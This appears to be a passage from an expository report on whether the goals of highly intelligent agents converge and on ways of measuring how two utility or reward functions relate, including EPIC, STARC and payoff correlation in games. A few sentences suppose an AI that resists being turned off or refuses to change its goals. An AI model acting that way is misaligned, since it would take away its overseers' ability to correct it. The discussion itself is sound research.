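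Conversely, two agents' goals can be independent even when intelligence completely determines goals. Suppose separate coin tosses decide whether each of two agents is highly intelligent, and every highly intelligent agent wants forest while every other agent wants farmland. An observer who learns one agent's goal can infer how intelligent that agent is, but learns nothing about the other agent. So even an observer who knew exactly how goals depend on intelligence would also need to know what the two agents have in common to work out the joint goal distribution.

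### Convergence through moral reasoning

Highly intelligent agents might have morality in common. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. If sufficiently intelligent agents would discover those facts, and if understanding them would motivate any agent to act on them, then highly intelligent agents should end up with similar goals. Armstrong cites András Kornai, whose starting point for work on AI morality is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

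Bostrom replies that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent could be excellent at planning and still lack a faculty that full moral understanding requires. It could also have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. This reply uses a narrower idea of intelligence than many moral realists have in mind. It defends the claim that such agents are possible, but a moral realist can accept that claim and still predict that most highly intelligent agents will converge in their goals.

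Armstrong's reply is more useful for judging that prediction. If an agent has an immoral goal and builds a more intelligent successor, it has a reason to give the successor the same goal, since this makes the goal more likely to be achieved. If such agents knew that intelligence led to moral goals, they would try to prevent that in their successors. For almost all superintelligent agents to converge, nearly all of these attempts would have to fail. Armstrong admits that the argument is weaker against the view that superintelligent agents cannot have some large categories of goals. The argument also assumes that the builders have a good chance of controlling their successors' goals.

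The Arbital article makes a related argument about agents that modify themselves. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, an AI that wanted only paperclips would decline to become benevolent, because it would predict fewer paperclips as a result. It could fully understand human moral arguments and still choose its actions by how many paperclips they would produce. But this argument applies to agents that already have a settled goal and can preserve it, so it doesn't rule out goals converging during training, before they are settled.

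*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that paperclip scenarios are therefore highly unrealistic. Bostrom agrees that evolution would shape goals, and he wouldn't be surprised if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and offspring. The disagreement is about whether the same holds for artificial minds, which don't need to have evolved. The forum post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that an agent's final goal may be arbitrary but doubts that this makes its way of pursuing the goal amoral. If that is right, two agents might behave more alike than their terminal goals suggest.

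Even full convergence would not guarantee mutual information between agents' goals. If every highly intelligent agent had the same goal and the observer already knew which one, the goals of two such agents would have a correlation over outcomes of 1 but a mutual information of 0 bits.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis under one reading but say that people use it in an invalid argument. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and reconsider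 it, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given and finds ways to reach it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imagined, massively improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who worry about such a system assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Since these ideas already go far beyond the game, Müller and Cannon ask why the system wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing a game with a young child can reconsider the point of the game and let the child win.

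Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it is hard to find any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, so it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental. He also argues that ethical thoughts would be accessible to the AI, at least in a weak sense. On this view, the AI could consider the idea that winning isn't everything and still keep trying to win.

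The main question is therefore whether considering a moral idea tends to change an agent's final goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. They also consider that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, but think that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it. The evidence from humans supports them to some extent, but it is unclear whether people who revise their goals are changing what they want for its own sake or finding better ways to get what they already wanted.

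Even if Müller and Cannon are right, two agents that reflect on their goals won't necessarily become more alike. Reflection increases agreement only if it leads both agents toward similar goals. Two people can think carefully about how to live and end up with less in common than before.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor's forum post *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, which Taylor calls diagonality, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. In Taylor's view, more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values identical.

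Taylor gives several arguments for this:

- Calculating expected utilities in a complex environment takes more computing power than any realistic agent has, so unintelligent agents tend to have preferences that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Others can exploit such preferences through a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off, which pushes more intelligent agents towards satisfying the axioms.
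- Intelligent agents change their picture of what exists. Human values took shape before anyone knew about modern physics, and there is no agreed way to translate them into its terms. Taylor suspects that even paperclips would seem a less natural thing to care about to an agent far more intelligent than a person.
- Values that reuse parts of an agent's mental architecture take fewer bits to describe. Some combinations of architecture and values are therefore simpler than others, and more likely to arise.

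Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose one walker thinks the chance of rain is 1/2, and another thinks it is 2/3 but assigns half as much utility as the first does to every outcome in which it rains. For any plan, the second walker's expected utility is exactly two thirds of the first's, so they always make the same choices. If an observer can't separate the walkers' values from their beliefs, Taylor doubts that intelligence can affect beliefs without also affecting values. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument about the axioms, because someone could reply that more reasoning changes only some beliefs, and that the rest are as independent of intelligence as values are.

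A commenter on the post objects that none of this refutes the weak thesis, since an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent utility function over a realistic picture of the world, if it developed along the right path. This seems correct, and most of Taylor's case is against the strong form. Taylor argues that the strong form matters more for forecasting, because correlations between intelligence and values would contradict it but not the weak one.

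The size of those correlations is unknown. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees away from full convergence, while the commenter suspects 60, and Taylor admits that it isn't clear what the number means. An observer therefore can't derive a joint distribution over goals from obliqueness. But the argument about mental architecture does give the observer a possible common cause to look for, which is a shared architecture. If some values are simpler to express in that architecture, both agents are more likely to have them.

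The preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis using AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but needs unlimited computing power. AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the choice of its underlying abstract computer, which the preprint treats as a form of embodiment. This shows that intelligence depends on how an agent is built. But contradicting the weak thesis would also require showing that, for some ordinary goals, every choice of computer works badly.

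### What to expect before measuring

Without a general law connecting intelligence and goals, an observer has to look at where two particular agents came from. Shared designers are an obvious source of dependence. Armstrong expects specific teams using specific methods to build the first human-level AI systems, and their training will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. He adds that human goals are the easiest for people to understand and therefore to try to implement. Bostrom similarly notes that if an agent's designers are competent, knowing who they are and what they want is enough to predict something about its goals. But related goals can conflict. If two rival companies each build an AI that wants only its own maker to win, learning one system's goal helps predict the other's, even though the two goals are opposed.

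Copying creates even stronger dependence. Armstrong argues that if even one person has ever had a particular goal, people able to build human-level AI could build one that shares it. He adds that the goal stops being unusual if someone makes millions of copies of that AI. Bostrom similarly suggests that digital copies of human brains might inherit their originals' motivations, though he warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motivations. A copy also doesn't always want the same outcome as its original. If the original wants its own survival above all, the copy may want to preserve itself rather than the original.

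Selection could make agents' goals more alike even if their designers had nothing in common. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post from 2026, accepts that strange goals are possible but argues that selection among competing, self-improving agents puts such goals at a disadvantage. It argues that selection favours goals that lead agents to become more intelligent, keep their options open and understand more of the world. In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises the possibility that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their own influence have a fundamental advantage. If so, selection would produce agents with the same kind of goal but opposed interests. For example, if there is room for only 100 agents and two types each want as many of their own type as possible, each place taken by one type is unavailable to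 the other.

An agent's goal can also depend directly on another agent's. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart one particular agent's plans, as some vengeful people try to do. Anyone who learns the target's goal also learns the anti-agent's, but the two goals conflict.

Training accidents that happen separately to each agent weaken the correlation between their goals. Armstrong asks why people who expect designers to miss their target assume that AI systems will converge on a few goals, when random errors could scatter them over many. In the forest and farmland example, more frequent accidents would lower q and bring the correlation closer to 0. An accident that affects both agents, such as an error in a reward function that two developers copy from the same source, can correlate their goals as any other common cause can.

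A large space of possible goals makes it unlikely that two agents share a goal by chance, but it does not make their goals independent. If two agents draw their goals separately from 1,000 equally likely ones, they share a goal with probability 0.001. Suppose instead that both learn from the same data, which is equally likely to be any of 1,000 kinds, each with its own typical goal. Each agent independently gets the typical goal with probability 0.9, and otherwise gets one of the other 999 at random. The agents then share a goal with probability 0.81, almost as high as if there were only two kinds of data and two possible goals. The mutual information is about 7.4 bits, compared with 0.32 bits in the two-goal case. A common cause makes one agent's goal far more informative about the other's in a large space because chance matches are rare there.

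Often the observer won't know whether the agents' goals have a common cause. In the example with two goals, suppose there is a 50% chance that two developers used the same data, and that otherwise they chose their data independently. The agents share a goal with probability 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66, the correlation between their goals is 0.32, and the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. These figures depend on the assumed 50% and 0.9, which the observer can revise after finding out how the developers chose their data or comparing the two systems' choices.

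## Comparing two known utility functions

An observer who knows both agents' utility functions can compare them directly, without asking where the goals came from. The comparison has five steps:

1. List the outcomes.
2. Choose a weight for each outcome.
3. Remove the arbitrary zero point and unit from each function.
4. Compute a coefficient.
5. Compare the coefficient with the values that unrelated goals would produce by chance.

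The choice of weights often matters more than the choice of coefficient, but it is easier to see why once the coefficient is clear.

### Correlation as an angle

The correlation in the four-outcome example is the Pearson correlation, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two agents' centred utility vectors. Each agent's vector has one coordinate per outcome, and subtracting the average from every coordinate centres it. This removes the arbitrary zero point and leaves the deviations calculated earlier, (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) for H and (−0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5) for A. Rescaling a utility function changes the length of its vector but not the direction, so the angle doesn't depend on either agent's unit. The vectors for H and A are at right angles, so their correlation is cos 90° = 0. The agent with utilities 0, 2, 1, 3, whose correlation with H is 0.8, is at 37° to H. With unequal weights,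 the observer subtracts the weighted average and multiplies each deviation by the square root of its outcome's weight before measuring the angle.

Other ways of removing the zero point can give different answers. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes setting a chosen outcome's utility to 0 and then scaling the vector to length 1. As with centring, two agents end up with the same vector exactly when they have the same preferences over gambles. But when their preferences differ, the angle between their vectors depends on the chosen outcome. Setting w's utility to 0 for both H and A gives a cosine of 0.33, while setting y's to 0 gives −0.33. Subtracting the average avoids this arbitrary choice.

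Many papers report a distance instead of a correlation. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation. It runs from 0 for identical preferences to 1 for opposite ones.

| Correlation | Angle | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.92 | 23° | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 0.87 |
| −1 | 180° | 1 |

A distance d corresponds to a correlation of 1 − 2d², so uncorrelated goals have a distance of about 0.71, not 0.5. A distance of 0.6 is a positive correlation of 0.28, not a slight conflict, and a distance of 0.7 means almost no correlation.

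### Rank correlations

An observer who knows only how each agent ranks the outcomes can use Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs of outcomes that the agents order the same way minus the share that they order in opposite ways. H and the agent with utilities 0, 2, 1, 3 disagree only about the order of x and y, so they agree on five of the six pairs. Kendall's coefficient is therefore 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67, and Spearman's is 0.8.

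Both rank coefficients depend only on the order of the utilities. Raising A's utility for x from 3 to 10 lowered the Pearson correlation with H to −0.20, but both rank coefficients remain 0. This is appropriate if the original numbers expressed only an order. If they represent preferences over gambles, the rank coefficients discard information that can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one agent gives five outcomes utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and −20. The agents agree on the order of six pairs and disagree on four, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.2, while Spearman's is 0. The Pearson correlation is −0.62, because the first agent's favourite outcome is by far the worst for the second. The Pearson correlation is therefore more useful for deciding whether to let the first agent take risks.

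None of these coefficients measures how strongly one agent cares compared with the other, because the utility functions alone don't determine a common unit. They also don't show which outcomes the agents agree about.

Kendall's coefficient is common in recent work on reward functions. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that handles ties to compare a reward function with a person's preferences over pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. If the two rankings agree on P pairs and disagree on Q pairs, while X pairs are tied only under the reward function and Y pairs are tied only for the person, the coefficient is (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)). In a small experiment, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the coefficient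 after every change, and agents later trained on their reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it.

It makes sense to compare whole trajectories because, as *LEMUR* (2026) warns, two reward functions can correlate well state by state and still order whole behaviours differently. For example, suppose the true reward alternates between 10.1 and −9.9 on one route and between 9.9 and −10.1 on another, and a learned reward function swaps the two routes' rewards. The correlation over single steps is 0.9998, but over 100 steps the true totals are 10 and −10 and the learned totals are −10 and 10, so the two functions favour different routes.

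### Choosing the outcome weights

The canteen example showed that a correlation can change while the agents' preferences stay the same. For H and A, the weights can even reverse its sign:

| Weights on w, x, y, z | Correlation between H and A |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | +0.41 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.41 |

Both agents prefer z to w, but H prefers y to x and A prefers x to y. The correlation is therefore 1 if only w and z have any weight, and −1 if only x and y do. An analyst could report any value in between by choosing the weights.

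Equal weights are the obvious default when nobody knows which outcomes will occur, and they prevent the analyst from ignoring an outcome by giving it no weight. But the correlation depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. If the analyst splits w and z each into two versions that differ only in a detail neither agent cares about, the list has six outcomes, and equal weights give a correlation of 0.21 instead of 0.

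A second option is to weight outcomes by how often some reference policy produces them. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy might be an AI system's behaviour before further training. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures the gap between a learned reward and the true one as the probability that they disagree about which of two responses from the reference policy is better, counting a tie under only one of the rewards as half a disagreement. Without ties, Kendall's coefficient is 1 minus twice this probability. This weighting suits questions about typical behaviour, and samples are easy to collect, but it reveals little about outcomes that the reference policy rarely produces. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to test sets, since optimising a learned reward moves the agent away from the test data.

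It can also make sense to restrict the list to reachable outcomes, meaning those that some available course of action could bring about. If nobody can bring about x or y, the disagreement between H and A over them has no practical effect. But which outcomes are reachable can change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers x to y to z and an agent that has learned to prefer x to z to y. The agent does what the user wants as long as x is available, but picks the user's least favourite outcome if it isn't. If the conclusion needs to hold when the environment changes, the list should therefore include outcomes that are unreachable now but could become reachable.

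The strongest reason to look at the outcomes an optimiser would pick is that a capable agent will try to bring them about, but giving weight only to those outcomes works poorly. If A always gets its favourite outcome, x, then only x has any weight and the correlation is undefined. If the observer gives equal weight to H's favourite and A's favourite, the correlation is −1 for any two agents with different favourites, even if they agree about nearly everything else. For comparing reward functions, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) recommends a large and diverse set of trajectories, because this tests how two functions rank trajectories far from the top as well as those near it.

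An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows what can go wrong with narrow weights. Their agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward function called Mirage that matched the true one everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave more reward than the real goal. They then measured its Pearson distance from the true reward, after a correction described below. The distance was 0.017 over the steps of an agent that moved at random and 0.00005 over those of an expert. Mirage looked almost perfect in both cases because neither agent often visited the spot. An agent that mixed expert and random moves got around the wall and wandered, and the distance over its steps was 0.397, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. Agents trained on Mirage got an average return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on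 the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of the plausible steps, which seems a good default for utility functions too. Computing the correlation under two or three other sets of weights is also worthwhile. If the sign changes, as it does for H and A, the observer should report the change instead of a single figure.

### Reward functions that look different but lead to the same behaviour

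A reward function assigns a reward to every step, and the agent maximises the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ is the present value of a reward of 1 received at the next step. Two reward functions can assign very different rewards to every step and still lead to the same behaviour, so correlating them directly can give a badly wrong measure of how closely the two goals are related.

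Suppose a robot can choose to end each step in the yard or at its dock, and γ is 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for each step that ends at the dock, and the other gives 2 for each step that starts there.

| Move | Pays on arrival | Pays on departure |
|---|---|---|
| Yard to yard | 0 | 0 |
| Yard to dock | 1 | 0 |
| Dock to yard | 0 | 2 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, the correlation between the two columns is 0. But every step that ends at the dock is followed by one that starts there, and a reward of 2 one step later is worth 1 now. The discounted totals are therefore equal, except that the departure function adds 2 if the robot begins at the dock. The robot can't affect where it begins, so both functions rank all its policies the same way.

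This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a trajectory, each state's contribution as a destination cancels its contribution as a starting point one step later. In the long run only −Φ(initial state) remains, which no policy can change. In the robot example, Φ is −2 at the dock and 0 in the yard. Gleave and colleagues cite a proof by Ng and others that any other addition to a reward changes the best policies for some reward function and environment.

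Comparing returns over whole trajectories removes the problem if all the trajectories begin in the same state. If they don't, a term that depends on the starting state remains, and it can give the correlation almost any value. In one of Gleave and colleagues' tests, where an agent moved along a line from random starting points, the Pearson distance between the returns of two equivalent reward functions was 0.56.

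### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced a method in 2020 that removes shaping before measuring anything. They called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, and the average is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. In words, EPIC adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state, and subtracts a constant. Any shaping changes these averages by exactly enough to cancel itself.

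For the robot's move from dock to dock, the arrival function gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the departure function gives 2 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. In standard form, both functions give 0.5 for any move to the dock and −0.5 for any move to the yard. EPIC then computes the Pearson distance between the standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps, which takes the place of the outcome weights. The distance here is 0, compared with 0.71 for the raw columns.

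EPIC distance bounds regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. If D is the EPIC distance between R and another reward function, the regret under R is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ measures the size of R's rewards. K must be large enough that no step is more than K times as likely under either function's best policy as in the chosen distribution. If the distribution leaves out a step that one of these policies takes, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

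The bound is loose. If every reward is either 1 or −1, two policies' returns can differ by at most 2 / (1 − γ). So even in the best case, K = 1, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above 0.97.

Skalse and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that EPIC's regret bound is proportional to the size of the rewards. Rewards can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same, so a regret well within the bound could still be most of the difference between those policies. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

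EPIC's standard form also depends on steps that may be physically impossible, such as jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that training never includes such steps, so a learned reward function may assign them meaningless values. Its alternative, DARD, averages over states that can follow the current and next ones. Skalse and colleagues reply that DARD still uses some impossible steps. In their example, an agent must visit three states in a fixed loop, and two reward functions differ only on steps that can't happen. Under each function, all policies are equally good, but the DARD distance between the two functions is positive.

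### STARC

Skalse and colleagues proposed Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, in 2023. It is a family of measures, all computed in three steps:

1. Convert each reward function to a standard form that removes both potential shaping and differences that disappear on average.
2. Divide by the size of the result, to remove the unit.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

When actions have uncertain effects, two reward functions can differ on individual outcomes but have the same expected value. Suppose an attempt to dock succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for each attempt, so every policy has the same expected return under both. The distance between these reward functions would generally be nonzero under EPIC but is zero under STARC.

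One way to do the first step is to use a value function V, which gives the expected discounted return from each state under a fixed policy. The standard form of a move is its expected reward, minus V for the current state, plus γ times the expected V for the next state. If the robot moves at random, V is 1 in both places under the arrival function, and 1 in the yard and 3 at the dock under the departure function. The move from dock to dock becomes 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 under the arrival function and 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 under the departure function. The other moves also have the same standard form under both functions, so the STARC distance is 0.

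Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same way. They also prove upper and lower bounds on regret. If switching from one policy to another is no worse under the second reward function, the loss under the first is at most U times the product of the STARC distance and the gap between the first function's best and worst policies. For some such switch, the loss is at least L times that product. U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two reward functions. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the gap. But a distance of 0.1 doesn't guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the gap, because U may be greater than 1.

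EPIC can't have a lower bound of this kind. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance that ignores the environment can, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference and nothing is ever lost. STARC has one because it takes the environment's transition probabilities into account, so its result applies only to that environment. For example, if docking attempts began to succeed more often by day than by night, the reward for success would favour daytime attempts and the reward for trying wouldn't, so the two rewards would no longer be equivalent. STARC therefore suits comparing two agents in a known setting, while EPIC is closer to a comparison of what they want across settings.

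In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure based on value functions. In larger environments, STARC has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale where a right angle is 1.41 and opposites are 2. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71, instead of 2, for the negative of the original, so the order was right but the range was too narrow. They suggest that the shaped copy's estimate was too high because the method adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Measuring a shaped copy is therefore a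 useful check when estimating distances this way, because it shows what estimate the method gives when the true distance is 0.

### Reward distances in 2025 and 2026

These methods need rewards for many combinations of states, and real datasets often lack most of them. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of a starting square and a destination, but an agent that can move only one square at a time makes fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this affects EPIC. In an environment with eight states, they applied random shaping to the same simple reward function 1,000 times and computed EPIC's standard form for one step, which should be the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about 33% of the steps missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. The missing steps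 still count in the denominators of EPIC's averages.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a measure called SRRD, which averages over steps like those in the data and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. In their experiments, it separated the reward functions of different agents better than EPIC or DARD. They object to STARC because estimating value functions can take almost as much computation as training an agent, which these distances were supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues think value functions are easy to estimate wherever reinforcement learning is possible. Both can be right, because a feasible method can still take too much computation when there are thousands of functions to compare.

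The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances when data with true rewards is available, and researchers still mostly use EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to show that extra training brought image-based reward models closer to the true reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) simplifies it to the plain Pearson distance for rewards that depend only on the current state. This is reasonable because any shaping other than a constant would make such a reward depend on the next state as well. The simplification would fail for the robot, because one function rewards it for the state it enters and the other for the state it leaves.

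The most detailed recent use is in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies language models that write reward functions for simulated robots and revise them after seeing the results. The models' functions had an EPIC distance from the reference reward of about 0.2 to 0.3 on one set of tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on another, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random functions. The models' distances correspond to strong correlations with the reference, between about 0.6 and 0.92.

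Yet the functions closer to the reference didn't produce robots that performed better. The rank correlation between a function's distance and its benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues had found that smaller distances did go with better behaviour in a maze. Learned reward functions at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 led to nearly perfect behaviour, and those at 0.57 and 0.78 led to very poor behaviour. The results may differ partly because the 2020 distances covered a much wider range. Another likely reason is that EPIC deliberately ignores shaping, which can help an agent learn faster. A distance between goals describes what a perfect optimiser would do, but a benchmark score also depends on how well a real agent learned in a limited time.

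### What chance alone would produce

Unrelated goals rarely have a correlation of exactly 0, and the standard deviation given earlier for chance correlations can be derived from the angle between the goals' vectors. With n equally weighted outcomes, centred vectors have only n − 1 perpendicular axes, because their deviations add up to zero. One of these axes can be placed along H's vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines of the angles between A's vector and the axes add up to 1. If A's goal has nothing to do with H's, A's vector is no more likely to point along one axis than another, so each squared cosine is 1/(n − 1) on average. The cosine for H's axis is the correlation. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1).

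The correlation expected by chance has a standard deviation of 0.58 for 4 outcomes and 0.045 for 500. On the Pearson scale, distances within one standard deviation of chance range from 0.46 to 0.89 for 4 outcomes, but only from 0.69 to 0.72 for 500.

If w, x, y and z are the only possible outcomes and the weights are right, a correlation of 0.41 is an exact fact about how H's and A's interests relate, whatever the comparison with chance shows. That comparison matters when the observer wants to infer something further, such as whether the goals have a common source or whether the agents would also agree about outcomes that aren't on the list.

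Unequal weights increase the scatter in the correlation, because a few outcomes dominate. The effective number of outcomes is roughly 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 this is 2.9, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.72. A more reliable method is to shuffle one agent's utilities among the outcomes many times and recompute the correlation each time. Four outcomes have only 24 possible orders, and under these weights each gives a correlation of at least 0.41 in absolute value. The correlation of +0.41 between H and A is therefore the weakest their utilities could have produced, so it is no evidence that their goals are connected.

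Similar outcomes also reduce the effective number. Suppose a list of 500 outcomes consists of 5 groups of 100, and both agents are nearly indifferent between the outcomes within a group. The list then contains only about 5 separate comparisons, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore less than one standard deviation from 0, but an observer who counted all 500 outcomes would put it almost nine standard deviations away.

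The reduction in the effective number of outcomes depends on both agents' utilities. If outcomes come in groups of m, and the utilities of two outcomes in the same group have a correlation of r for H and q for A, grouping multiplies the variance of chance correlations by about 1 + (m − 1)rq. With 50 groups of 10 and r = q = 0.8, this factor is 6.8, so the 500 outcomes are equivalent to about 74 independent ones and the standard deviation of chance correlations is 0.12. If A's utilities vary independently within each group, q is 0 and there is no reduction, however similar the outcomes seem to H.

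If each agent gives similar utilities to the outcomes within a group, the observer should shuffle whole groups. Shuffling single outcomes would break up that similarity and make the scatter expected by chance look too small. The same applies to steps from one trajectory, which tend to resemble each other. For reward distances, the simplest check is to measure random reward functions on the same data, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did. Its baselines of 0.65 and 0.74 correspond to correlations of about 0.16 and −0.10, so the distance expected by chance can differ from the theoretical 0.71.

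## Measuring shared and opposed interests in games

When two agents interact, neither chooses the outcome alone. A game table lists one player's actions as rows and the other's as columns, with a pair of payoffs in each cell. If the payoffs are utilities, an observer can compare the players' utilities across the cells as across any other list of outcomes. But the players' choices determine which cells occur, so it is less obvious how much weight each cell should get.

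Games are easiest to classify when the players' interests are either fully shared or fully opposed. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome, as when two drivers want only to avoid a collision and don't care who gives way. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a penny from the other if the sides match, and loses a penny if they don't.

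In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to place other games between these extremes. He wanted a score that is highest for common-payoff games, lowest for constant-sum games and unchanged by rescaling or shifting one player's payoffs. He also thought the score might need a direction, since one player can act in the other's interests without the other doing the same.

### Payoff correlation in the prisoner's dilemma

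Correlation meets Turner's basic requirements. It is 1 for a common-payoff game and −1 for a two-player constant-sum game, as long as the payoffs vary. The prisoner's dilemma is a good test because it mixes shared and opposed interests. Two suspects each choose whether to cooperate with the other by staying silent or to defect by confessing:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
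| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so cooperating is a dominated action. If both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

With the four outcomes weighted equally, each player's average payoff is 2.25. From left to right and top to bottom, Row's deviations from that average are 0.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −1.25, and Column's are 0.75, 2.75, −2.25 and −1.25. The average product of the paired deviations is −2.56 and the variance of each player's payoffs is 3.69, so the correlation is −0.69.

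This figure combines a correlation of +1 across the two cells where the players act alike, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, with a correlation of −1 across the two cells where they act differently. If the two cells in each half are weighted equally, the correlation for the whole table reaches 0 when the players act alike about 86% of the time.

The correlation also depends on the payoffs. With 11, 10, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the correlation is only −0.18. Under equal weights, the correlation is negative in every symmetric prisoner's dilemma but can be anywhere between −1 and 0.

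The correlation is negative because the rules of the game allow only four combinations of the two suspects' payoffs, and in two of them one suspect does very well while the other does very badly. If every combination were available and equally likely, the correlation would be 0. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that either suspect wants to harm the other, since each may care only about their own sentence.

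### Whether dominated cells should count

Turner had considered correlation and objected that it gives weight to outcomes no sensible player would bring about. Suppose two people each choose A or B. They win $2 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and their utilities equal their winnings. The correlation between their utilities is 1. Then suppose each has a third option, which is to forgo any winnings and hand the other person $5. This is worse for the giver whatever the other person does, so neither would choose it. Yet the correlation over the nine possible outcomes of the larger game is −0.92.

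One response is to delete dominated actions before calculating the correlation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, and a correlation over a single cell is undefined. Another response is to weight each cell by how often the players reach it, but the correlation is still undefined if they always reach the same cell.

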